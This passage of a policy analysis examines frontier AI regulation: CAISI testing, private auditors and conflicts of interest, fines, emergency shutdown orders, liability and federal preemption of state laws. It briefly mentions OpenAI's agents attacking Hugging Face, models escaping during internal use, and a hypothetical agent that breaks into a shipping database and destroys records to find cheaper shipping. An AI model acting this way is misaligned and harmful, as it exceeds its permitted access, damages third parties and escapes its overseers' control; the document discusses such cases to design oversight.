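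CAISI has no power to compel anything, and its position in Washington is uncertain. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the executive order of June 2026 gave CAISI no role in the new voluntary review of models, and that the Commerce Department would not discuss why. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order also shortened the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. An uplift trial with several hundred volunteers would be very hard to finish in 30 days unless the testers had recruited the volunteers in advance.

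Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that an earlier version of the White House plan was not meaningful oversight, because the review carried no consequences, and was not independent, because the companies under review helped design the process. Both criticisms also apply to the current agreements. Still, the 2025 flaws show that a tester with no formal power can make a model safer when the company wants to cooperate.

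### The 31 December deadline

The Trump administration has also turned to private auditors. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord gave no dates, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced deadlines in early December, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then.

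The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the audits have no deadline. Since the standards are the companies' own, the auditors may do no more than check compliance, and the company in the example would then pass again. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not one of the six.

The administration trusts companies to arrange their own checks on the grounds that they know the technology best. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The official also complained that the top developers had not agreed on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps are good but rest on "their goodwill", which he said is not sufficient. Companies' expertise is a good reason to let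 them run tests, but they still have an interest in a favourable result.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under most of these proposals, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The July FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules prevent outright bribes, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. With about five frontier developers in the market, an auditor that loses one client loses perhaps a fifth of its possible business, which gives it a reason to write a lenient report even without a bonus.

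King expects competition to have the opposite effect. Auditors and IVOs would build track records, and King argues that no developer would want one known to be slow, incompetent or more expensive. But the customer here is the company being examined, and a developer with a weak framework might value an IVO that is fast, cheap and undemanding. King's other incentive, the threat of losing a licence, is more convincing, provided the government has enough staff to recognise shoddy work.

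Good evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

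The rechecks would be harder to copy than the payment system, because the adequacy of a safety framework is far harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. The bill does not provide for random assignment or require developers to change IVOs after a number of years. Khan recommends rotation and independent selection.

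Developers can reasonably object to having an auditor assigned to them, since they would have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. An administration could use assignments to punish a company it disliked. Random selection would limit that abuse. The government could keep a list of licensed firms, remove any with a conflict of interest, let the developer reject one, and choose randomly from the rest. A levy on developers would cover the fees. This would work well with ten firms on the list but change little with two.

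### Independent of whom?

Personal and professional ties can also create conflicts of interest. METR, which also tests frontier models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

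Both facts show how hard it would be to apply the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an IVO demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, though neither shows that METR's findings were wrong. The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that build them, and King expects former engineers from those companies to staff the new IVOs. The Commerce Department would exclude most of the experts if it read "independence" strictly, but a loose reading would allow an engineer to assess a former employer while still holding its shares.

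Government evaluators would have the same problem. Khan thinks CAISI can hardly avoid hiring from the developers and recommends recusal rules, conflict-of-interest firewalls and cooling-off periods. Congress could require evaluators to sell any shares in a company before assessing it. It could also bar them from assessing a recent employer or taking a job with a company they have just assessed. Some good candidates would refuse those terms, especially if they can't easily sell their shares yet. Marriages and friendships are harder to regulate, but an evaluator can disclose them and withdraw from the assessment.

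Elon Musk has suggested having American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead of using outside evaluators. The developers have the expertise, but each would have a reason to exaggerate problems in its rivals' models and an even stronger reason to learn how those models work.

### Too few people to do the work

The most practical objection to all these plans is the shortage of auditors. Khan writes that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". In her Washington Examiner article, Hadfield names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the strongest independent groups and notes that they depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Larger firms such as the contractor Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, but Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance. They often do not measure,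 for example, how frequently a model creates software vulnerabilities.

Hadfield treats the shortage as a reason to license private IVOs. The tests needed for serious oversight do not exist yet, and she argues that a guaranteed market would draw investment and talent into developing them. Khan starts from similar facts but concludes that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest, because there are only about five frontier developers. By contrast, FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, relies on accredited private assessors because there are too many services for the government to assess directly.

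A rough calculation supports Khan on scale. If five developers each produce eight significant model versions a year, 40 versions need evaluating annually. A team of ten that takes six weeks over each one could evaluate about eight a year, so five teams, or 50 specialists, could cover one kind of risk. Four kinds would take 200 specialists. At $400,000 each, they would cost $80 million a year, less than the $100 million that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI.

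Finding 200 such people would be much harder than finding the money. Khan notes that running the tests costs little compared with training a model, and that the main constraints are expert staff and classified computing. Special hiring powers could help CAISI recruit faster but would not close the pay gap with industry. Private IVOs could pay more, but they would recruit from the same small group.

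The two approaches can be combined. Government staff could test for biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, where classified knowledge matters most, while private auditors check records and internal controls, which takes more ordinary auditing skills. Khan also considers a hybrid reasonable if the number of models grows. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Congress would at least learn whether a private market was emerging, because the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs.

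The EU's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, but a company that searches early and cannot find a qualified one may go ahead without one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. This is fair to the company, but the exception will apply most often while evaluators are scarce, which is also when the least is known about how to test these models.

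### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

The companies that objected to deep outside access during the drafting of the EU Code were right that it creates security risks. Every additional copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a small nonprofit cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large developer can.

But assessors can do most of their work without taking a copy. They can test a model on the developer's machines and read sensitive documents on site. The July FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying by compliance auditors and require them to review material on the premises. For IVOs, the developer's security measures must be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. This disclosure matters because a clean report means little if the assessor never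 saw the model without its safeguards. Congress should extend the disclosure rule to compliance auditors, since a ban on taking notes could make a long audit almost impossible.

### What if the test is not finished in time?

OpenAI's blueprint would let developers "deploy without penalty" if CAISI lacked the staff, equipment or capacity to finish its compulsory evaluation by the legal deadline.

Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, considers this rule the blueprint's crucial weakness. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and a model would be released if the regulator was too busy to evaluate it. Khan writes that this "inverts the usual precautionary logic". The rule could also give a developer that expects a bad result a reason to submit when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff for two at once.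 If three developers submit models in the same week, one model may reach the public untested.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for a deadline. Without one, an underfunded or hostile agency could block a model indefinitely and never find anything wrong with it. Khan accepts that there is real value in not letting a single government censor block a company's release. The blueprint would also delay the requirement until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it would make developers publish CAISI's findings and their own responses. But if CAISI misses its deadline, there may be no findings to publish, so the public would lose that protection too.

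Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension is the better safeguard, because nobody can predict the workload exactly. The extension could also depend on what testers had already found. If early tests showed no sign of a dangerous capability, the developer could release the model on schedule while the remaining tests continued. If they showed a large increase in novices' success, CAISI could take another 30 days, during which the developer could give access only to a small group of vetted users.

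The July FRONTIER Act avoids the deadline problem by not requiring an outside assessment before release. An IVO monitors the developer continuously, but its next full report could come up to six months after a new model reaches the public. The MONITOR Act, by contrast, would bar developers from releasing a model without approval. That protects the public if testing falls behind, but a shortage of evaluators could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

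## What should happen when a developer fails or a model is too dangerous?

A government can punish a developer for breaking a rule, or it can stop a dangerous model. Punishment comes months or years after a breach, but officials may have to stop a model within hours, before anyone has proved that the developer did anything wrong. A careful company can still build a dangerous model, so a law that only punishes breaches will sometimes leave officials unable to act. Neither power compensates the people a model harms, who have to rely on lawsuits.

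### Fines and who can seek them

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists four grounds for a fine under SB 53: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can bring the case.

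New York's RAISE Act has the same four grounds and also leaves these cases to the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Summaries of the act give different caps because its old text is still online. A legal research site's copy of New York General Business Law's *§ 1422* (2026) has the original $10 million cap, but the final act from the New York State Senate repealed that text. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms the lower caps. The state's new AI office can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register.

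Both states' main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller one that never publishes a transparency report faces no fine under either.

The July FRONTIER Act would make every frontier developer subject to fines and count each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who opted into the federal scheme, could sue and ask a court to order compliance. In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fine itself, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

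The table applies each maximum to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue that commits one breach lasting 90 days.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who brings the case | Maximum in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, final | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation |
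| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general or participating state attorneys general | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $600 million |

California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. The company in the table earns $1 million in about 26 minutes.

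Suppose this company could make an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching early, with a one in three chance of getting caught. The expected fine would be about $330,000 in California, $30 million under the federal bill and $200 million in the EU. Only the EU's expected fine would exceed the gain. A state prosecutor could try to count several violations, since neither state act defines how to count them. If the company skipped four tests on each of three models, twelve violations would cost up to $12 million in California and $34 million in New York, still less than the $50 million gain.

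Defenders of small fines can reply that a public lawsuit may drive away a developer's customers and investors, which matters more than the fine. They can also argue that heavy fines for breaking a framework would encourage companies to promise less. Drafters could address the second point by linking fines to revenue but reserving the highest for companies that hide a danger or lie about it. A company that admitted missing an ambitious target would pay much less.

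The Washington Examiner reported that under the June draft of the federal bill, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit against a developer by filing its own. The July bill keeps this rule, and the state case resumes only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding resolution. The rule protects a developer from two governments suing over the same breach, but it would also let an administration friendly to the developer take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

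### The emergency order, step by step

Fines are of little use when a model is about to cause a disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised California's law for lacking any emergency response. The July FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. If the secretary served an order on 1 March, the process would run as follows:

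1. Before 1 March, the secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement.
2. The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
3. On 1 March, the provisional order takes effect. It sets out the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the danger.
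4. By 11 March, the developer may request a hearing. The secretary must share the evidence, has the burden of showing that it is adequate, and must rule within 30 days of the request.
5. By 15 April, 45 days after it took effect, the provisional order lapses. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order first, with written findings of fact and reasons.
6. A final order issued on 14 April lasts 90 days, until 13 July. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

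The developer can ask the secretary to lift an order at any point, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. It can also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. Anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

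An order can be narrow. For example, the secretary could bar a model from answering questions about pathogens or limit access to vetted customers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. For an open-weight model, the order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not others who had already downloaded the weights.

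### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that officials would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. For example, a developer would have to report any loss of control of a model, but the secretary could stop the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The objection is only partly right, because the secretary could act on the risk of a large disaster before one happened.

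The trigger could be too broad. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that any model that poses such a risk today qualifies, even if the disaster might be years away. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster to be close. Congress could settle this by requiring a finding that the harm could happen before officials had time to use their ordinary powers.

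Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of proposals from California and Congress in November. It also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. A developer may switch off its own website quickly but struggle to find every copy of a model running on a cloud company's computers. Regular drills would show how long a shutdown takes and which hospitals or businesses would lose a service they depend on.

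The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

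The secretary would also need enough staff who can tell a real emergency from a false alarm, since an understaffed office could miss a dangerous model or stop a safe one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many jobs the July bill gives the under secretary, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every developer's incident report. The bill provides no money for this work except registration fees, which can cover only the cost of registration.

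### Could a government misuse the power?

A commerce secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help its rival. The July bill provides some protection against this by requiring the secretary to give reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders.

But the secretary also appoints the hearing officer, and courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. In the example, the developer would wait 44 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. A company that earned $20 billion a year from the suspended model would lose about $2.4 billion in revenue by then, even if a judge later found the order baseless.

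A temporary emergency order can become a long one, as has happened with electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) describes the energy secretary's authority over the temporary operation of the power system in emergencies. In May 2025, just before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used this authority to keep it open for 90 days, then renewed the order at least twice that year. The department said the region risked running short of power, while critics said there was no emergency. The FRONTIER Act's final orders also last 90 days, with no limit on renewals.

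Under Anthropic's leaked October draft, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. This would strongly protect against political misuse, but a judge with no technical staff might need weeks to understand the evidence. A ruling also cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

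Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model immediately but requiring a judge to approve the order within, say, seven days. Federal judges already decide urgent requests for restraining orders that quickly. The judge would need to decide only whether the evidence justified a short pause, and the full case could follow.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* notes that the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. This helps explain why Hashim thought the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft.

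Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not use another law to avoid the hearing and the time limits. But officials could still justify a measure like the June export controls on Anthropic's models with a different reason, such as protecting military secrets.

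### Approval before release, or power to intervene?

Under an emergency power, a model stays in use until an official acts, while a licensing law keeps it off the market until an official approves it. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or uncertain, because delay can leave a dangerous model in use under an emergency power or keep a useful one from the public under licensing.

| Proposal | What the government could do | When it could act |
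|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Issue corrective orders and block dangerous models | When a developer has a fault to fix or a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval | Before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Block release and issue emergency halts | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
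| Senate negotiators' draft | Block release, subject to challenge in federal court | When the government judges certain models unsafe |
| Amodei's November proposal | Block training, internal use or release | On finding an unacceptable risk to the public |

Corrective orders would fill a gap in the July FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, an IVO could find that a very large developer's safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate and recommend a fix. The developer would have to describe its response, but no clause clearly requires it to follow the recommendation. It could be fined for refusing the IVO access or misreporting the findings, but apparently not for openly declining to make the fix. The secretary could issue an emergency order only if the danger was imminent. With a corrective order, the regulator could require the fix while the model stayed in use.

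Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing makes the developer show that a model is acceptable before the public is exposed to it, which is especially valuable for open-weight models. It also means officials do not have to notice a danger first. However, it delays every model, including the harmless ones. If a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 90-day wait for approval would result in about 250 deaths that could have been prevented. Licensing is also open to political misuse, because an official who disliked a company could leave its application unanswered. A deadline for decisions, written reasons for any refusal and a quick appeal would make that harder.

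The SAFE AI Act's sponsors present its emergency power as limited, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The commerce secretary would get this authority almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other provisions would take effect 18 months later. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would not have the bill's safety standards to judge it by.

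When Stan described the Senate draft in September, negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. A right to challenge a block in court means little until the text specifies whether the model stays off the market during the case.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block training because a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves could steal its weights, or it could escape during internal use at the company. The July FRONTIER Act already covers development, so its secretary could also stop a training run, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence would be hard to get because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to rely on predictions from smaller models or tests of unfinished versions.

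A pause in training is at least reversible, since the developer can save the model and resume later. If the run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 45 days would cost $216 million, though the developer could use many of them for other work. A targeted order that let training continue but required tests at set points would cost much less and give officials better evidence.

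### Who pays the people harmed?

New York's act does not let victims sue over a violation, but it does not affect their rights under other laws. If a model contributed to someone's injury, that person could still sue the developer for negligence and use a skipped test as evidence. The act also lets the developer argue that someone else was responsible, such as the person who misused the model. California gives whistleblowers a right to sue over retaliation, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can obtain only court orders and legal fees.

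In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already matter in such cases. For example, a court could find an AI developer careless for ignoring a cheap safeguard in a published standard.

The SAFE AI Act would go further, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a business tells an AI agent to find cheaper shipping, and the agent breaks into a shipping company's database and destroys records worth $3 million. Under negligence law, the shipping company would have to find out which precautions the developer had failed to take, using evidence the developer holds. Under the SAFE rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the shipping company might only have to show that the model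 did the damage and that nobody intended it. If the business had told the agent to break in, the action would be intended, and the business would be the more obvious defendant.

This rule would give developers a reason to prevent damage that no regulator had thought of. It is also fair to the shipping company, which never agreed to take the risk. But the developer might have to pay even after taking every known precaution, or after a customer connected the model to tools the developer had never tested. It might respond by limiting useful agents or refusing to publish model weights. Congress could let a developer that has paid the victim recover part of the cost from a customer who made the model more dangerous.

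Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A developer worth $200 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most a fifth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that US law caps a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry, which speeds up compensation but does not limit the harm. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance would help victims of smaller accidents, but preventing catastrophes still depends on rules and the power to stop a model.

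The European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim for a death, an injury or damage to personal property without proving that the developer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. Companies cannot claim, so the shipping company would have to rely on other laws.

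### Should following the rules protect a developer?

Developers argue that a company that meets the government's standard should not lose a lawsuit because a jury prefers a different standard. A legal shield would also reward compliance and make insurance easier to get. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield conditional on transparency about their models.

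Disclosure alone is a poor reason to shield a company from liability, because a company can accurately describe a dangerous model. Shielding a company for following its own framework would be worse. The company in the previous section, with its 40-point threshold for biological help, would pass its compliance audit and then escape liability for an attack that its weak threshold allowed. OpenAI's June blueprint avoids this by offering no blanket protection for severe harms. Khan regards liability as the backstop for the blueprint's other duties, but also as the part that is hardest to define.

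American courts already give medical device makers more protection from lawsuits when the government has reviewed their devices more carefully. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that approval after a full federal safety review blocks many lawsuits over a device's design. Makers get much less protection for devices that reach the market through a quicker review, which mainly compares them with existing products.

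AI law could follow the same principle. A compliance audit would not protect a developer from liability, though the developer could use it as evidence of care. A favourable adequacy assessment might create a presumption that the developer acted reasonably, which a victim could rebut. Only full government testing of the model against a binding safety standard would justify stronger protection, and a developer that hid a known danger would lose that protection.

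American courts generally protect military contractors from liability for equipment built to a design the government approved, as long as the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that protections written for traditional weapons can cover AI companies even for risks they should have anticipated. A company that barely tests its model knows of few dangers, so it can keep the protection while telling the government little. Congress could prevent this by denying AI developers the protection for any danger that competent testing would have found.

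## Should national rules override state rules, and which agency should be in charge?

A valid federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, so Congress could override some or all of the state duties and fines described so far.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A federal law might require developers to publish a safety framework but not to undergo audits. If that law were a floor, Illinois could keep its audits. If it were a ceiling, Illinois could no longer enforce them, and no government would require an audit. If the law did not mention state laws, the audits would probably survive, because courts then usually set aside a state law only when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Opponents of state rules therefore want an explicit ceiling.

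### From executive order to floor

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

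The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right about the executive order, under which the government can go to court and withhold money but cannot repeal a state law. Regulations can displace state law if Congress has authorised them, but an FTC policy statement is not a regulation. Still, a state may back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its act in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

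The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that Lori Trahan's office expected the bill to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another California law on watermarks. The office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", a category that does not appear in the draft.

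Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the freeze would have reached much further. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a child-safety law for companies that run chatbots might be blocked if they could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the freeze would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have blocked laws that states had not yet written, while models were improving quickly.

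The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three subjects. Trahan's November revision went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. The December SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act also leave stronger state laws in place. But the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's leaked October draft included an override, so the next Congress could still return to overriding stricter state laws.

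If federal law sets a floor that states can exceed, someone must decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required an annual audit by a firm the developer chose, and a state required one every two years by a firm the state chose. Each law would be stronger in one respect. Federal health privacy law sets a similar floor, and its regulations define when a state rule is "more stringent". An AI law could do the same and compare individual duties instead of whole statutes. The developer might then need both audits.

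### What section 9 blocks and what it saves

Section 9 of the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
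- regulate companies and people that use AI, as long as this puts no duties on how developers build, test or release models;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI;
- set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the word "new" in the clause could defeat that aim. If it means "passed after this act", all three laws would survive because they already exist. If it means "additional to the federal duties", California could keep requiring a safety framework, since the federal bill requires one too. Judges may consult a sponsor's summary, but they give priority to the text. The ambiguity would be removed if the bill named the state provisions it displaces.

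Section 9 also restricts states on matters that the bill itself does not regulate. It defines a developer as almost any company that builds or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold, and its incident clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". It might therefore block a state law requiring chatbot makers to report suicides among adult users, although the federal bill would not require those reports. The clause's heading refers to frontier AI, which would help the state defend its law in court, but limiting the definition to frontier developers would be safer.

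In another respect, the clause is surprisingly narrow. None of its three subjects covers rules on how a developer must run its research, unless the rule involves outside approval or checking. The clause might not override California's SB 27, which would cap the computing power used for frontier research, but it would override a much milder state law that added one item to transparency reports. Companies would argue that a cap frustrates the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

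The most serious problem is timing. Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, while no developer would need a federal framework until 1 March 2028. Khan warned about this gap in reviewing OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

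Unlike the June freeze, section 9 never expires. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive court review. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties on free-speech grounds but left section 9 in force, neither the states nor the federal government could require disclosure. A clause reviving the state laws in that event would prevent this.

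### One rulebook or fifty?

Companies and the bill's sponsors object to the cost of complying with many different laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A better argument is that developers sell the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there.

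National security is another reason for Congress to act. Judging some biological, nuclear and cyber risks requires classified knowledge that federal agencies have and state agencies mostly lack. Even ARI, which opposes broad preemption, would accept a narrow federal override on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control once a strong federal system is working. This is a substantial concession because those subjects make up most of SB 53.

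States reply that they can act faster. In June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI advanced quickly. Congress's record supports their argument. It has passed no frontier AI law, and it failed to pass broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024, partly because of disputes over preemption, while many states enacted their own privacy laws.

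Advocacy groups also fear that a national standard would remove more protection than it adds. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that one "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a broad federal ceiling on state rules could leave rules written in 2026 in force when models are far more capable. Bullock would accept one-to-one preemption, in which federal audits replace state audits and federal incident reports replace state ones.

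The July bill moved toward that position and won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed it after the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases. One-to-one preemption is a fair exchange if the federal duty is at least as strong as the state duty it replaces and a regulator can update it. If either condition is missing, a federal minimum that states can exceed is safer.

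### Do the state laws actually conflict?

So far there is little evidence that state rules conflict. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that where New York's law still differs from California's, it mostly adds duties, such as registration and a shorter reporting deadline. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. Cooley concludes that companies can feasibly use a single compliance programme for both states.

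Both laws also let a developer report incidents under a federal standard and send the state a copy of the report, if the state regulator has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without overriding either law.

Complying with additional state laws still costs money. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year complying with California's law, and each further state adds $200,000 for lawyers and filings. Three states would cost $2.4 million and fifty would cost $11.8 million, or about 2.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The fifty-state figure is only a forecast, but the laws may well diverge. California is considering a threshold of one death or serious injury, Michigan is considering a much lower compute threshold, and New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule. Congress therefore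 has a reason to coordinate these laws before more states pass their own, although there is not yet a conflict between them that it needs to fix.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible laws around a few core protections, which Congress could later turn into a national standard. The company calls this plan "reverse federalism" (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*). This has already happened to some extent, since the June draft borrowed from SB 53.

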